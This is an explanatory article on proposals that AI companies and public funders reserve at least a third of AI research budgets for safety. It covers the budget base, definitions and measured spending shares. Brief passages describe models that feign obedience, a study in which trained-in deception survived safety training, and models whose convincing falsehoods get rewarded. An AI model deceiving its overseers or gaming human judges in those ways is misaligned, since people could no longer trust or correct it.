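# Proposals to reserve a fixed share of AI research budgets for safety

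## What a fixed-share rule is and why people propose one

A fixed-share rule for AI safety requires the holder of an AI research budget to spend at least a set percentage of it on making AI systems safe. In October 2023, a group of prominent researchers, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, asked AI companies and governments to put at least one third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* the following May, repeated the request to major technology companies and public funders.

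Legislatures and agencies sometimes require that a certain percentage of a public research budget go to a particular purpose. This share is called a set-aside. In AI, though, a fixed share would mostly affect private companies, because they do most of the spending.

### What the money buys

US federal funding for AI research and development has levelled out at around $3.3 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*. Anthropic, a frontier developer (one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), spent more than twice that on computing alone in 2025. Computing accounted for $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

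Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It requires specialised chips, data centres and electricity, and is the largest item in a frontier developer's research budget. Developers also use compute for work other than research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

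The rest of a research budget goes on people and data. Developers pay researchers and engineers, buy or license text and images, and hire people to write and grade example answers that a model can learn from. Some also give grants to universities and independent groups. Public funders do roughly the reverse, spending most of their budget on grants and a smaller part on compute.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. An engineer who finds a way to train a model to the same level of skill with half the chips is doing capabilities research, because the developer can use the spare chips for a stronger model. Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, or to measure their dangers. For example, a researcher might examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has computed the right answer but is about to output a wrong one.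 This doesn't make the model more skilful, but it gives the developer a way to catch a failure that would otherwise look like an ordinary mistake.

Bengio and colleagues argued that money also affects capabilities and safety research differently. A developer can advance capabilities by training a bigger model with more compute, whereas most of the safety problems on their list need dedicated research and may need breakthroughs. However, people disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and some work counts as both.

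Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety research, capabilities research and serving customers as competing uses of the same stock of chips. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it can't train the next model or earn revenue. A minimum level of safety spending therefore leaves fewer chips for customers or the next model, which gives companies a reason to resist it even when they agree that the research is worth doing.

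### The economic case for intervening

A developer bears only part of the harm that its systems could cause. Economists call the part that falls on other people an externality. Suppose that a safety project costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of expected damage, of which the developer would have borne $5 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The project is worth ten times its price to society, but the developer would lose $5 million on it, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will turn it down. Bengio and colleagues described this problem when they warned of companies cutting corners on safety and "leaving society to deal with the consequences". The gap between the total harm and the developer's share is widest for the worst outcomes, because no company can pay more in damages than it owns. A milder version of the problem appears even with everyday errors such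 as toxic output or unqualified advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that pays for safety training before it bargains with its business clients over the fee for using the model. The clients gain from having fewer accidents, but the fee returns only part of that gain to the provider, so the provider may stop investing too early.

Safety findings also benefit rivals who did not pay for them. Once one laboratory publishes a way of detecting deceptive answers, every competitor can use it without leaving less for the others, which makes the finding a public good. The legal article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has to be paid for up front, whatever comes of it, while much of its value spills over to others. Firms usually do too little research under these conditions, which is the standard justification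 for public research grants. Aaron Dorshow of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that competition makes matters worse, because companies racing one another put their money into the race. Governments face much the same problem, since research that one country funds protects people everywhere and each country therefore has some reason to wait for the others. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements, called AI safety a "global public good" in a 2024 statement, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. If both arguments are right, companies and states spend less on safety than would be best for everyone.

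The size of the shortfall is less clear. Companies have selfish reasons to invest in some safety, because a chatbot that insults customers is hard to sell. In Tsoy's model, the provider earns something from safety even though it isn't liable for accidents, and competition generally pushes the client firms to invest *more* than would maximise the industry's profit. But Tsoy sets aside catastrophic risks, which are the ones that most worry the scientists who want a fixed share. Some developers also have duties beyond those to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. That duty has not removed the competitive problem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,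 reads the filing as showing that the company will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

The economic case also supports spending more on safety, but it does not favor a fixed percentage over other ways of raising spending. Legal liability would shift the cost of accidents back onto developers. Public grants, which ARI wants from Congress, would pay for the research directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests compulsory insurance, under which insurers or the AI companies would in effect fund safety research jointly. A fixed share is practical because it can be applied without first estimating the damage from a future accident, but this also means that nothing in the rule ties the percentage to the size of the danger.

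### The five parts of a rule

A fixed-share rule must specify five things: the percentage, the base (the total to which the percentage applies), what counts as safety research, who must comply, and who checks compliance. Public discussion tends to focus on the percentage, which means very little without a defined base.

An invented budget shows how much depends on that choice. A developer spends $12 billion a year. Its research and development budget is $6 billion, made up of $4.8 billion for training and research compute, $0.9 billion for research staff, $0.2 billion for data and $0.1 billion for university grants. It spends another $3.6 billion on compute for customers and $2.4 billion on sales and administration. The law requires it to reserve "one third" for safety.

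| Base | Size of the base | One third of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of research staff | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Compute for training and research | $4.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| All research and development | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| All compute | $8.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| All spending | $12.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

The sum owed varies more than thirteenfold, even though the company and the percentage stay the same. The spread is narrower with real accounts, but still large. One third of Anthropic's whole compute bill for the first half of 2026 is about $3 billion, while one third of the part that Tom's Hardware assigned to training, research and internal use is about $2 billion. The second figure is based on an estimate, because Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

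A drafter could also define the share by headcount. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) judged companies this way, noting that only a few hundred people work on making AI systems safe. Headcount is easy to understand, but a company could assign a third of its researchers to safety and give them only 2% of its chips.

The rule also needs to state the date on which the base is measured. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged 20% of the compute it had secured *to date* to one branch of safety research. That amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the total grows. Gan's calculations use a scenario in which a developer's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, 20% of today's compute would be only 5% of the total a year from now.

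How much a rule changes depends on how it defines safety research. Supporters want additional spending, meaning safety spending that would not have happened without the rule. But a company can also comply by relabelling existing work as safety research. Suppose the invented developer must spend $2 billion on safety and has so far booked $0.5 billion. If it reclassifies $1.5 billion of work on making its chatbot follow instructions, it meets the requirement without changing what any of its researchers do. A narrow definition makes relabelling harder, but it may exclude useful work that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

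The scientists' request covered large companies and public funders, so a lawmaker would have to decide which companies count as large. A rule for frontier developers alone would cover most of the compute that worries its supporters and exempt a start-up with ten employees. It would also need a test of who is at the frontier, and companies just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there. A lawmaker would also have to decide whether each company must do the research itself. The IDAIS scientists proposed independent international funds, paid for by states, philanthropists and corporations, that would "eventually" equal a third of spending on AI research and development. A developer could pay into a fund like that and leave the research to others.

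Compliance is easiest to check when a rule covers physical things. Gan, drawing on earlier work on compute governance, notes that outsiders can detect and count chips and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling a safety experiment from a capabilities experiment is much harder, since both may consist of training a model and measuring what it does. A financial auditor could confirm that a developer spent $2 billion, but confirming that the money went to safety research would require technical staff and access to the experiments, and developers guard their methods and results.

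### Absolute sums, parity and voluntary targets

Governments usually fund safety work with an absolute sum. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight* (2026), and its US counterpart gets $10 million. Those amounts stay the same until a minister or a legislature changes them, however much AI companies spend. A fixed share rises and falls with the total it is taken from. In Gan's scenario, a constant 5% of compute provides twice as much computing for safety after six months as it did at the start, without any new decision. This automatic growth is a large part of the appeal of a percentage in a fast-growing industry. But a developer that halves its research budget also halves what it owes to safety, even if the models it has already released are as dangerous as before.

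Parity means equal spending on safety research and capabilities research. If a budget covers only those two, parity requires more safety spending than a one-third floor does. With the invented developer's $6 billion research budget, parity would require $3 billion for safety, while a one-third floor would require $2 billion and leave $4 billion for capabilities. The two rules require the same amount only if another third of the budget goes to other work.

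A voluntary target may have the same percentage and base as a rule, but nobody outside the company can make the company meet it. OpenAI's 20% target was voluntary. The company chose the number and could decide what counted towards it. If it fell short, the only penalty was embarrassment, and that depended on outsiders being able to find out.

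## What the scientists asked for in 2023 and 2024, and the reasons they gave

The one-third figure became widely known through three texts published within seven months. The first, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), came out on 24 October 2023, about a week before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. It described the expected dangers of advanced AI and proposed priorities for research and regulation. Its 24 authors included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the last of Tsinghua University in Beijing, as well as the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

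A second request followed on 31 October, in a joint statement from the first IDAIS meeting. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had convened the meeting earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The statement, which appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), has 19 signatories. Only six of them, not including Hinton, had also signed the previous week's paper. By the end of October, 37 people had signed at least one of the two requests.

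*Science* published the third text, a revision of the first paper, on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision, had joined the group, bringing it to 25 authors.

### What each text asks for

In 2023 Bengio and colleagues devoted one sentence to funding. They called on companies and public funders to allocate at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, and described this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The 2024 sentence is nearly the same, but it also ties the money to a longer list of research problems. The IDAIS signatories made one request of developers and another of governments.

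| | Paper of October 2023 | IDAIS statement of October 2023 | *Science* paper of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Major technology companies and public funders | Leading AI developers and government agencies | Major technology companies and public funders |
| Share | At least one third | At least one third for developers, "at least the same proportion" for governments | At least one third |
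| Base | The payer's AI research and development budget | Developers' AI research and development; unspecified for governments | The payer's AI research and development budget |
| Purposes | Safety and ethical use | AI safety for developers; academic and non-profit research on safety and governance for governments | A longer list of research problems, together with safety and ethical use |
| Force | Request | Request for a commitment | Request |

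"Major tech companies" and "leading AI developers" do not cover exactly the same companies. A retailer with a large AI department is a major technology company but may be far from the frontier, and a specialist laboratory with far fewer staff can be a leading developer. None of the three texts sets a size or capability threshold above which the share would apply.

The proposals differ more in what the money is for. "Ethical use" is a broad phrase, and the 2023 paper lists discrimination by algorithms among the harms already visible, so a company could reasonably count work on fixing a biased hiring tool towards its third. The IDAIS signatories defined safety more narrowly. They wanted advanced systems to follow their designers' intentions and appropriate norms, to withstand both malicious users and rare failures, and to stay under sufficient human control. Their English text calls for spending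 on "AI safety", while the Chinese text calls for spending on AI safety research. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a developer reading that text could argue that protecting its models from theft counts.

For the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues added problems whose solution would help governments and the public as well as developers, such as finding better ways to assess a system's risks and building tools to defend society against AI-enabled attacks when other precautions fail. They also suggested that governments could offer prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it, as well as ordinary grants. This is a sensible way to pay for results, but it is hard to reconcile with an annual share. A government that promises $500 million for a working method of detecting deception spends nothing until the method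 exists, and they do not specify whether the promise would count toward the share in the meantime.

The texts all present the share as a request, although their authors asked for legal duties on other matters. In the 2023 paper, they argued that regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents, and that the law should hold developers accountable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. The IDAIS signatories recommended mandatory registration and compulsory outside audits, but only called on developers to make a "minimum spending commitment". The University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), lists what the authors wanted governments to do. The one-third share is not on that list and appears only further down, in remarks by co-author Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto.

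TIME blurred this by listing "ensuring" that companies and funders spend a third on safety among the paper's policy recommendations to governments, which a reader could easily take for a proposed law. A release from the publisher of *Science*, which appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, gave the figure as one third of "their budgets" rather than of their research budgets. For the invented developer with $12 billion of total spending and a $6 billion research budget, that change would double the required safety spending from $2 billion to $4 billion. A press officer was probably just shortening the text, but a legislator who started from the release would draft a very different rule from one who started from the paper.

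### The same proportion of what?

IDAIS asks government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", but neither the English nor the Chinese text specifies the total to which the proportion applies. There are at least three ways to interpret that total.

The request most naturally means a third of the government's own spending on AI research and development. The US federal government spends about $3.3 billion a year on this, so a third would be $1.1 billion.

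The proposal could also mean a third of federal AI research grants to universities and non-profit groups, since the signatories name those recipients. If such grants made up $1 billion of the federal total (an invented figure), the amount for safety would fall to about $330 million.

The remaining possibility is that governments should spend as much public money on independent safety research as companies spend on their own. This would fit the idea that someone other than the developer should check its work. It is also by far the most expensive option. By the Tom's Hardware estimate, a third of Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use would cost about $4 billion a year. To match that one company, the US government would have to spend more on safety than it now spends on all AI research.

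The signatories most likely meant the first. But the clause covers only money that goes to academic and non-profit researchers. A state body such as the UK's AI Security Institute does safety research with its own staff, so on a literal reading its budget would not count towards the government's third.

### The reasons they gave

The scientists' first argument is that safety research is neglected. In the 2023 paper they wrote that humanity was "pouring vast resources" into more powerful systems and far less into safety. The 2024 version adds an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. That estimate comes from sorting published papers by topic, so it doesn't measure spending. A company can spend heavily on safety and publish nothing, or publish a dozen cheap papers while using its chips to train the next model. If spending were divided in the same proportions as publications,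 reaching a third would mean raising safety's share by a factor of between 11 and 33.

Their next argument is that greater capability is unlikely to solve some safety problems by itself, and in 2023 they listed five. AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Researchers cannot read a large model's inner workings and have to learn about it by trial and error. Developers discover some abilities only during training, or well after release, so they need better ways to find hazardous ones early. Future systems may also learn to feign obedience, which the authors described in 2023 as a failure known only from theoretical models. (By the time of the *Science* version they could cite an experiment from January 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to deceive and found that the behaviour survived safety training.)

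The remaining entry, on oversight and honesty, offers the best reason in the paper for asking for a proportion of the budget rather than a fixed sum. Developers often train a model by having people judge its answers. When a weak model gets something wrong, its answer tends to look wrong, and the judge marks it down. A stronger model can give a false answer that convinces the judge, and training then rewards the falsehood. Greater capability can therefore make the problem worse. If it does, a developer that spends more on capabilities also needs to do more oversight work, and a sum that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's. Bengio and colleagues do not spell out this step, but Dawn Song, a co-author and specialist in AI security at Berkeley, came close to it in the University of Oxford release when she said that safety work needs dedicated resources to "keep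 up with the pace" of capabilities.

However, the argument doesn't establish a particular share. It would support a third if a third was right to begin with and oversight then became harder at the same rate as capability budgets grew, but nobody has measured either condition. If the difficulty of oversight rises more slowly than spending, a fixed share would eventually fund more safety research than anyone can use. If it rises faster, a third would stop being enough.

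The request begins with the words "Given the stakes". The authors thought that AI systems might outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, and that the worst outcomes included large-scale loss of life and human extinction. They also thought time was short, because technology companies had the cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. They compared AI with climate change, which took decades to be acknowledged. Bengio said in a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2023) that investment in safety "needs to happen fast", because AI was progressing much faster than the precautions.

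Someone who accepts these stakes has good reason to want more safety research, but the stakes are a poor guide to how much more. The danger of extinction would justify spending a third of the budget, half of it, or nine-tenths, as long as each extra dollar still reduced the danger. A drafter needs to know how much another dollar achieves once the easy projects are funded, and the three texts contain no estimate of that.

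The request covers present harms as well as future ones because the scientists believed that the two often share mechanisms and solutions, so investment in safety would "bear fruit on multiple fronts". An engineer who learns why a model fails to follow its instructions may help both a bank with an unreliable chatbot and a laboratory worried about losing control of its systems. This argument is plausible for some work, but the overlap has a drawback for a fixed share, because a company that can choose which safety work to fund will prefer the work that pleases its customers.

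### Where the number came from

None of the three texts derives the one-third figure. In the 2023 paper, the sentence after the request cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), but the citation is attached to the words "addressing these problems". The cited paper describes research topics and gives no figure for funding. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety should be "a leading research priority" and later that it must become "a top priority", but they don't say what share of a budget either would require.

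They do argue for starting early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that found about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety are made early in its development. They give the internet as an example of starting late. Its designers built it as an academic tool without much thought for security, and engineers have been patching it for decades. They add that safety methods need time as well as expert review, since even in mathematics a flawed proof of the four colour theorem went unchallenged for years. These arguments concern when to spend on safety rather than how much. A developer could follow the advice with a modest budget at the start of each project, but not by spending a third of its budget on late repairs.

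Hendrycks and colleagues also scored 12 research problems for importance, neglect and tractability, meaning how much progress researchers could expect. The scores are rough judgements from 2021 and some must be out of date, but they still show that neglect alone is a weak reason to fund a problem. Of the three problems scored as most neglected, one was the use of machine learning to defend computer systems, where they expected a large research effort to be highly productive. The other two, preventing unintended consequences and clarifying which values a system should pursue, received the lowest score for tractability, meaning that even a large effort was not expected to achieve much at the time. By contrast, adversarial robustness, the effort to protect models from inputs designed to fool them, was already among the most heavily researched topics at the leading conferences.

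A budget holder who suddenly had to spend a third of its money on safety would therefore find projects more easily on some topics than on others. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that if everyone moved to the neglected problems at once, those problems would stop being neglected. They thought progress depended on a large and capable research community, which takes longer to build than a budget takes to change. This favours raising the share over several years, an option that neither Bengio and colleagues nor the IDAIS signatories discuss.

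A separate policy supplement to the 2023 paper called for oversight of frontier models through licensing, a registry, protection for whistleblowers, and powers to audit developers and pause their work, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023). TIME observed that the paper's proposals as a whole were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts from that May. That helps to explain why two dozen people could agree on a text, though not why they chose one third rather than a quarter or 40%. The most likely reason is that one third is a round figure, large enough to force a change while leaving most of the budget alone.

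### "Comparable to their funding for AI capabilities"

The scientists' explanation of the figure does not quite fit it, because a one-third minimum for safety research would equal capabilities spending only if another third of the budget went to work that is neither.

If safety receives one third of the budget and a fraction *n* goes to neither safety nor capabilities, capabilities receive 2/3 − *n*. Safety then receives 1/(2 − 3*n*) dollars for every dollar that goes to capabilities.

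| Share going to neither | Safety | Capabilities | Safety spending per $1 of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | $0.50 |
| 10% | 33.3% | 56.7% | $0.59 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 46.7% | $0.71 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | $1.00 |

Some of a research budget may go to work that is neither safety nor capabilities research, but people may disagree about how much. A frontier developer might point to its work on running existing models more cheaply, or on fitting them into office software. A sceptic would call much of that capabilities research. The choice of classification could move the ratio of safety to capabilities spending from a half to one with no change in what the developer spends.

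A charitable reader could take "comparable" to mean "of the same order". A one-to-two ratio of safety to capabilities spending fits that meaning when set against a world in which safety makes up 1–3% of the total. On this reading the phrase is a loose description, and only the one-third share is binding. A stricter reader could take the phrase as a second condition, so that a company must spend at least a third on safety and also roughly match its capabilities budget. For a company with nothing in the "neither" column, that would raise the requirement to about half.

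For public funders, the phrase can have the opposite effect and set a lower target than the floor. If a health ministry spends 10% of its AI research money on making models more capable and most of the rest on using them to read scans, safety spending comparable to its capabilities spending would be about 10% of the budget. The floor would require more than three times as much. The sentence covers two kinds of funder and fits neither exactly. A law could keep the fraction and drop the comparison with capabilities spending.

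### Other figures in circulation

The scientists asked for "at least" one third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In the University of Oxford release, Hadfield complained that AI laboratories spend far less on safety than on making their systems more capable, and said that a third "should be the minimum".

In June 2024, BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported Hinton's views on whether companies would put aside roughly a third of their *computational resources* for safety testing. A third of the invented developer's compute, including the chips that serve customers, is worth $2.8 billion, so this version would take more from the company than a third of its research budget would. It would also fund a narrower task, because testing finished or nearly finished models is only one part of safety research. This version is closer in form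 to OpenAI's 20% pledge, which was also a promise of compute.

Hinton doubted that companies would do this voluntarily. He was more hopeful about compulsion because "it would be equally difficult for all of them." A laboratory that gives up a third of its chips while its rivals keep theirs will probably fall behind, but if every laboratory gives up a third, their ranking need not change. Compulsion goes further than the papers Hinton signed, which only request the share, and it fits the economic case for intervention better than a voluntary target does. But a national law binds only the companies within its reach, so a foreign competitor could keep its chips. Hinton answered that no country wants a superintelligent system to take over, and that this shared interest will force governments to coordinate. He may be right about the interest, but as he acknowledged, the same governments were already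 competing for the lead.

Chinese scientists asked for the same fraction as their Western colleagues. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed both requests in October 2023. Lan Xue of Tsinghua University and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law co-wrote the first, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI signed the second. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI announcement, Ya-Qin Zhang said that governments and companies should "invest heavily" in frontier safety research, but did not name a percentage.

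### Objections at the time, and the replies

Critics in October 2023 mostly objected to other parts of the programme. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, rejected the premise that the risks of current AI needed such urgent measures, according to VentureBeat's *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton*. If he was right, there was little reason to move a third of the world's AI research budget, since most of the case for doing so rested on systems that did not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues partly answered this in the paper, arguing that society must prepare for the largest risks well before they materialise. The two sides disagreed about how soon dangerous systems would arrive and how bad they would be.

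According to Carrier Management, some companies had responded to calls for regulation and for a pause by warning of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. In the Oxford release, Russell called the complaint "ridiculous", saying that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. He had made the same comparison the previous autumn. But it concerns the number of rules, and a requirement to spend a third of a development budget on safety would be expensive even if it were the only rule a company faced.

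TIME reported that some developers and commentators had warned that a licence requirement would favour large companies, which can bear the burden of getting one. Russell called this "utter nonsense on stilts". Bengio called it a "completely false argument", saying that only the developers of the largest and most capable models would need a licence.

A modified form of the objection applies to the one-third share, though nobody in that exchange was talking about it. A percentage burdens small companies less than a licence fee does, because a company with a tenth of the budget owes a tenth as much. It is harder on a company that is trying to catch up. If building a competitive model takes $4 billion of capabilities spending, a newcomer needs $4 billion without a floor and $6 billion with a one-third floor, assuming it has nothing in the "neither" column. The established companies must meet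 the same floor, but they have customers to help pay for it. Bengio's reply would still partly work, since the scientists addressed their request to major companies and leading developers, and a newcomer would be exempt until it became one.

Russell also told TIME that the authors had tried to offer thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". That is a fair description of their relationship to the AI companies, although a few had ties to industry. The disclosures in the *Science* version show that Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023 and that Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. A more obvious interest is that nearly all the authors work at universities, and some of the public money they asked for would go to their own field. Scientists who ask for research funding are usually in this position,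 and it does not make them wrong about the danger, but it is a reason to want someone other than the recipients to justify the size of the share.

Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, a co-author, said in the Oxford release that the right kind of regulation would give companies "economic incentives" to shift resources from capability to safety, and that universities needed more public funding. The 2023 paper similarly expects legal liability for harm to encourage investment in safety. Under that approach each company would choose its own share according to how much damage it thought it might have to pay for, so the legally binding parts of the scientists' programme do not depend on a fixed percentage.

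### What later statements ask for

The IDAIS scientists met again in Venice in September 2024. Much of their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is about proving that AI systems are safe. It proposes that developers of systems above certain capability thresholds be required to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a design is safe, which independent experts would audit. It also proposes that states agree on emergency plans and set up an international body to bring their safety authorities together.

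The signatories shifted the focus from the developer's own budget to a proposed series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. These would pay for independent research, including ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI systems. The text has circulated in two versions with different targets. In one, the funds would "eventually" equal a third of spending on AI research and development. In the version held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, they would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending. The looser wording is easier for governments to accept but impossible to enforce, because 5% and 30% could both qualify.

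The change of recipient may matter more than the missing number. Under the Ditchley Park request, a developer would spend its third on its own staff and chips, and could keep the results to itself. The signatories said that advances in safety should be "shared widely", but they did not make sharing a condition of the commitment. An independent fund would avoid that problem and leave the developer less room to decide what counts as safety. However, outside researchers often lack the access to the newest models that a developer's own safety team has. The 2024 statement is inconsistent about who should pay. Its overview names governments and philanthropists as the funders, for the sake of independence, but its detailed section adds corporations.

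By 2026 a different request had gained attention. In an open letter, employees of AI companies had called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist and Khan, of the US policy research group the Institute for Progress, responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards AI systems that do AI research by themselves, but were less sure how much this would speed up capabilities or how severe the resulting risks would be. They concluded that some preparatory action was warranted.

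The call for a slower pace came before the one-third request. In March 2023, Bengio and Russell both signed a letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Under a one-third floor, a company may spend as much as it likes on capabilities as long as it spends one dollar on safety research for every two on capabilities. A limit on pace would restrict capabilities work regardless of how much the company spent on safety. A fixed share suits people who think that safety research can keep up if it has enough money, while those who doubt that money can buy the necessary breakthroughs in time have more reason to ask for a slower pace.

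## What counts as safety research, and how much is spent on it now

Estimates of the share of AI research that goes to safety range from about 2% to about 18%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what analysts counted, and none measured what frontier developers spend. To reach a third, a funder at 18% would need to roughly double its safety work, while one at 2% would need to multiply it many times over.

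### Counting papers

Bengio and colleagues took their 1–3% estimate from a 2022 study by Toner and Acharya and from the Research Almanac, an online collection of statistics on published research. Both come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs the almanac through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO).

ETO counts a paper as safety research if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This deliberately broad definition applies to any AI system and covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, monitoring and alignment with human intentions. A paper on making an AI system read blurred X-rays more reliably therefore counts as much as one on deception by a frontier model. ETO excludes general improvements in accuracy, most work on privacy, most policy research,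 and abstract argument about what fairness means.

To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the same articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them keyword matches, and used them to train a classifier to sort the whole database. According to ETO's *Documentation* for that database, 73.1% of the papers the classifier picks are about safety, and it finds 79.8% of all the safety papers. For every 1,000 papers it picks, it wrongly includes about 269 and misses about 185.

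Those errors nearly cancel in the total. However, ETO measured them on articles drawn partly from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety papers are much rarer in the database as a whole, so a larger share of the safety labels there may be wrong.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that about 45,000 safety articles were published from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over the period, but the rest of the field grew too. The share also varies by country. Using an earlier round of ETO's data, Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021.

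The newest edition of the almanac covers 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies about 2 million articles in the whole field. Safety's share is therefore just under 3%, though the figures are rounded and would fit anything from 2.5% to 3.2%.

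These figures don't reliably show a rise from 2% to 3%, because revisions to ETO's data can easily outweigh a one-point change in the share. In the previous edition, American authors wrote 30% of safety articles, or about 13,500. The new edition counts fewer American safety articles, even though ETO's own table shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Between editions, ETO had improved its records of where authors work.

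A larger problem for anyone planning a floor is that the almanac covers only published work in English. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the almanac, companies may leave an unknown amount of their research unpublished. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety papers includes Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This is unsurprising because the almanac counts safety papers about any kind of AI system, but it suggests that the count is a poor measure of safety spending.

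### Sorting grants by hand

Grants are a better guide to spending than papers because each grant comes with a sum of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated how much of the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) AI funding supports "trustworthy AI", a label that overlaps with safety research but also covers privacy.

The Federation's analysts searched for AI awards by the NSF's computer science directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and found around 1,000 a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and classified each award by its main purpose: robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy, general capabilities, or the use of existing AI in another field. They dropped awards that turned out not to concern AI and recorded a second or third purpose for projects that seemed to have several aims.

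Robustness received about 6% of the AI funding, and interpretability and fairness received about 2% each. Privacy's share grew from under 1% in 2018 to about 5% or 6% in 2022 (the Federation gives both figures). The total share spent on safety depends on which of these categories count as safety research.

| What counts as safety | Share of NSF funding for AI |
|---|---|
| Programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI | about 2.5% |
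| Awards mainly for robustness or interpretability | about 8% |
| Those, plus awards mainly for fairness or privacy | 10–15% |
| All awards with trustworthy AI as at least a partial aim | about 18% |

The top row uses a different base from the others because it compares about $20 million for dedicated programmes with nearly $800 million for AI research across the whole NSF. Even so, the NSF could truthfully say that it spends either a fortieth or almost a fifth of its AI money on safety.

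The sample is too small to show much about single years. With 100 awards, a topic that receives 2% of them appears twice, and missing one would halve its measured share. Chance alone leaves a range of about 4% to 8% for robustness over all five years, even assuming awards of equal size. The growth in privacy research is also hard to reconcile with the Federation's finding that the overall share showed no trend. Funding for the other topics may have fallen, but noise is at least as likely to explain the discrepancy.

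The Federation asks readers to treat the figures cautiously, because sorting the awards depends on personal judgement and abstracts leave things out. The awards also all predate ChatGPT, and a project on making an image classifier reliable may do little for a system that writes and runs its own code. The 10–15% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share a public funder spent on safety, broadly defined, before 2023, but we can learn very little from it about research on controlling advanced systems.

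### What companies and foundations spend

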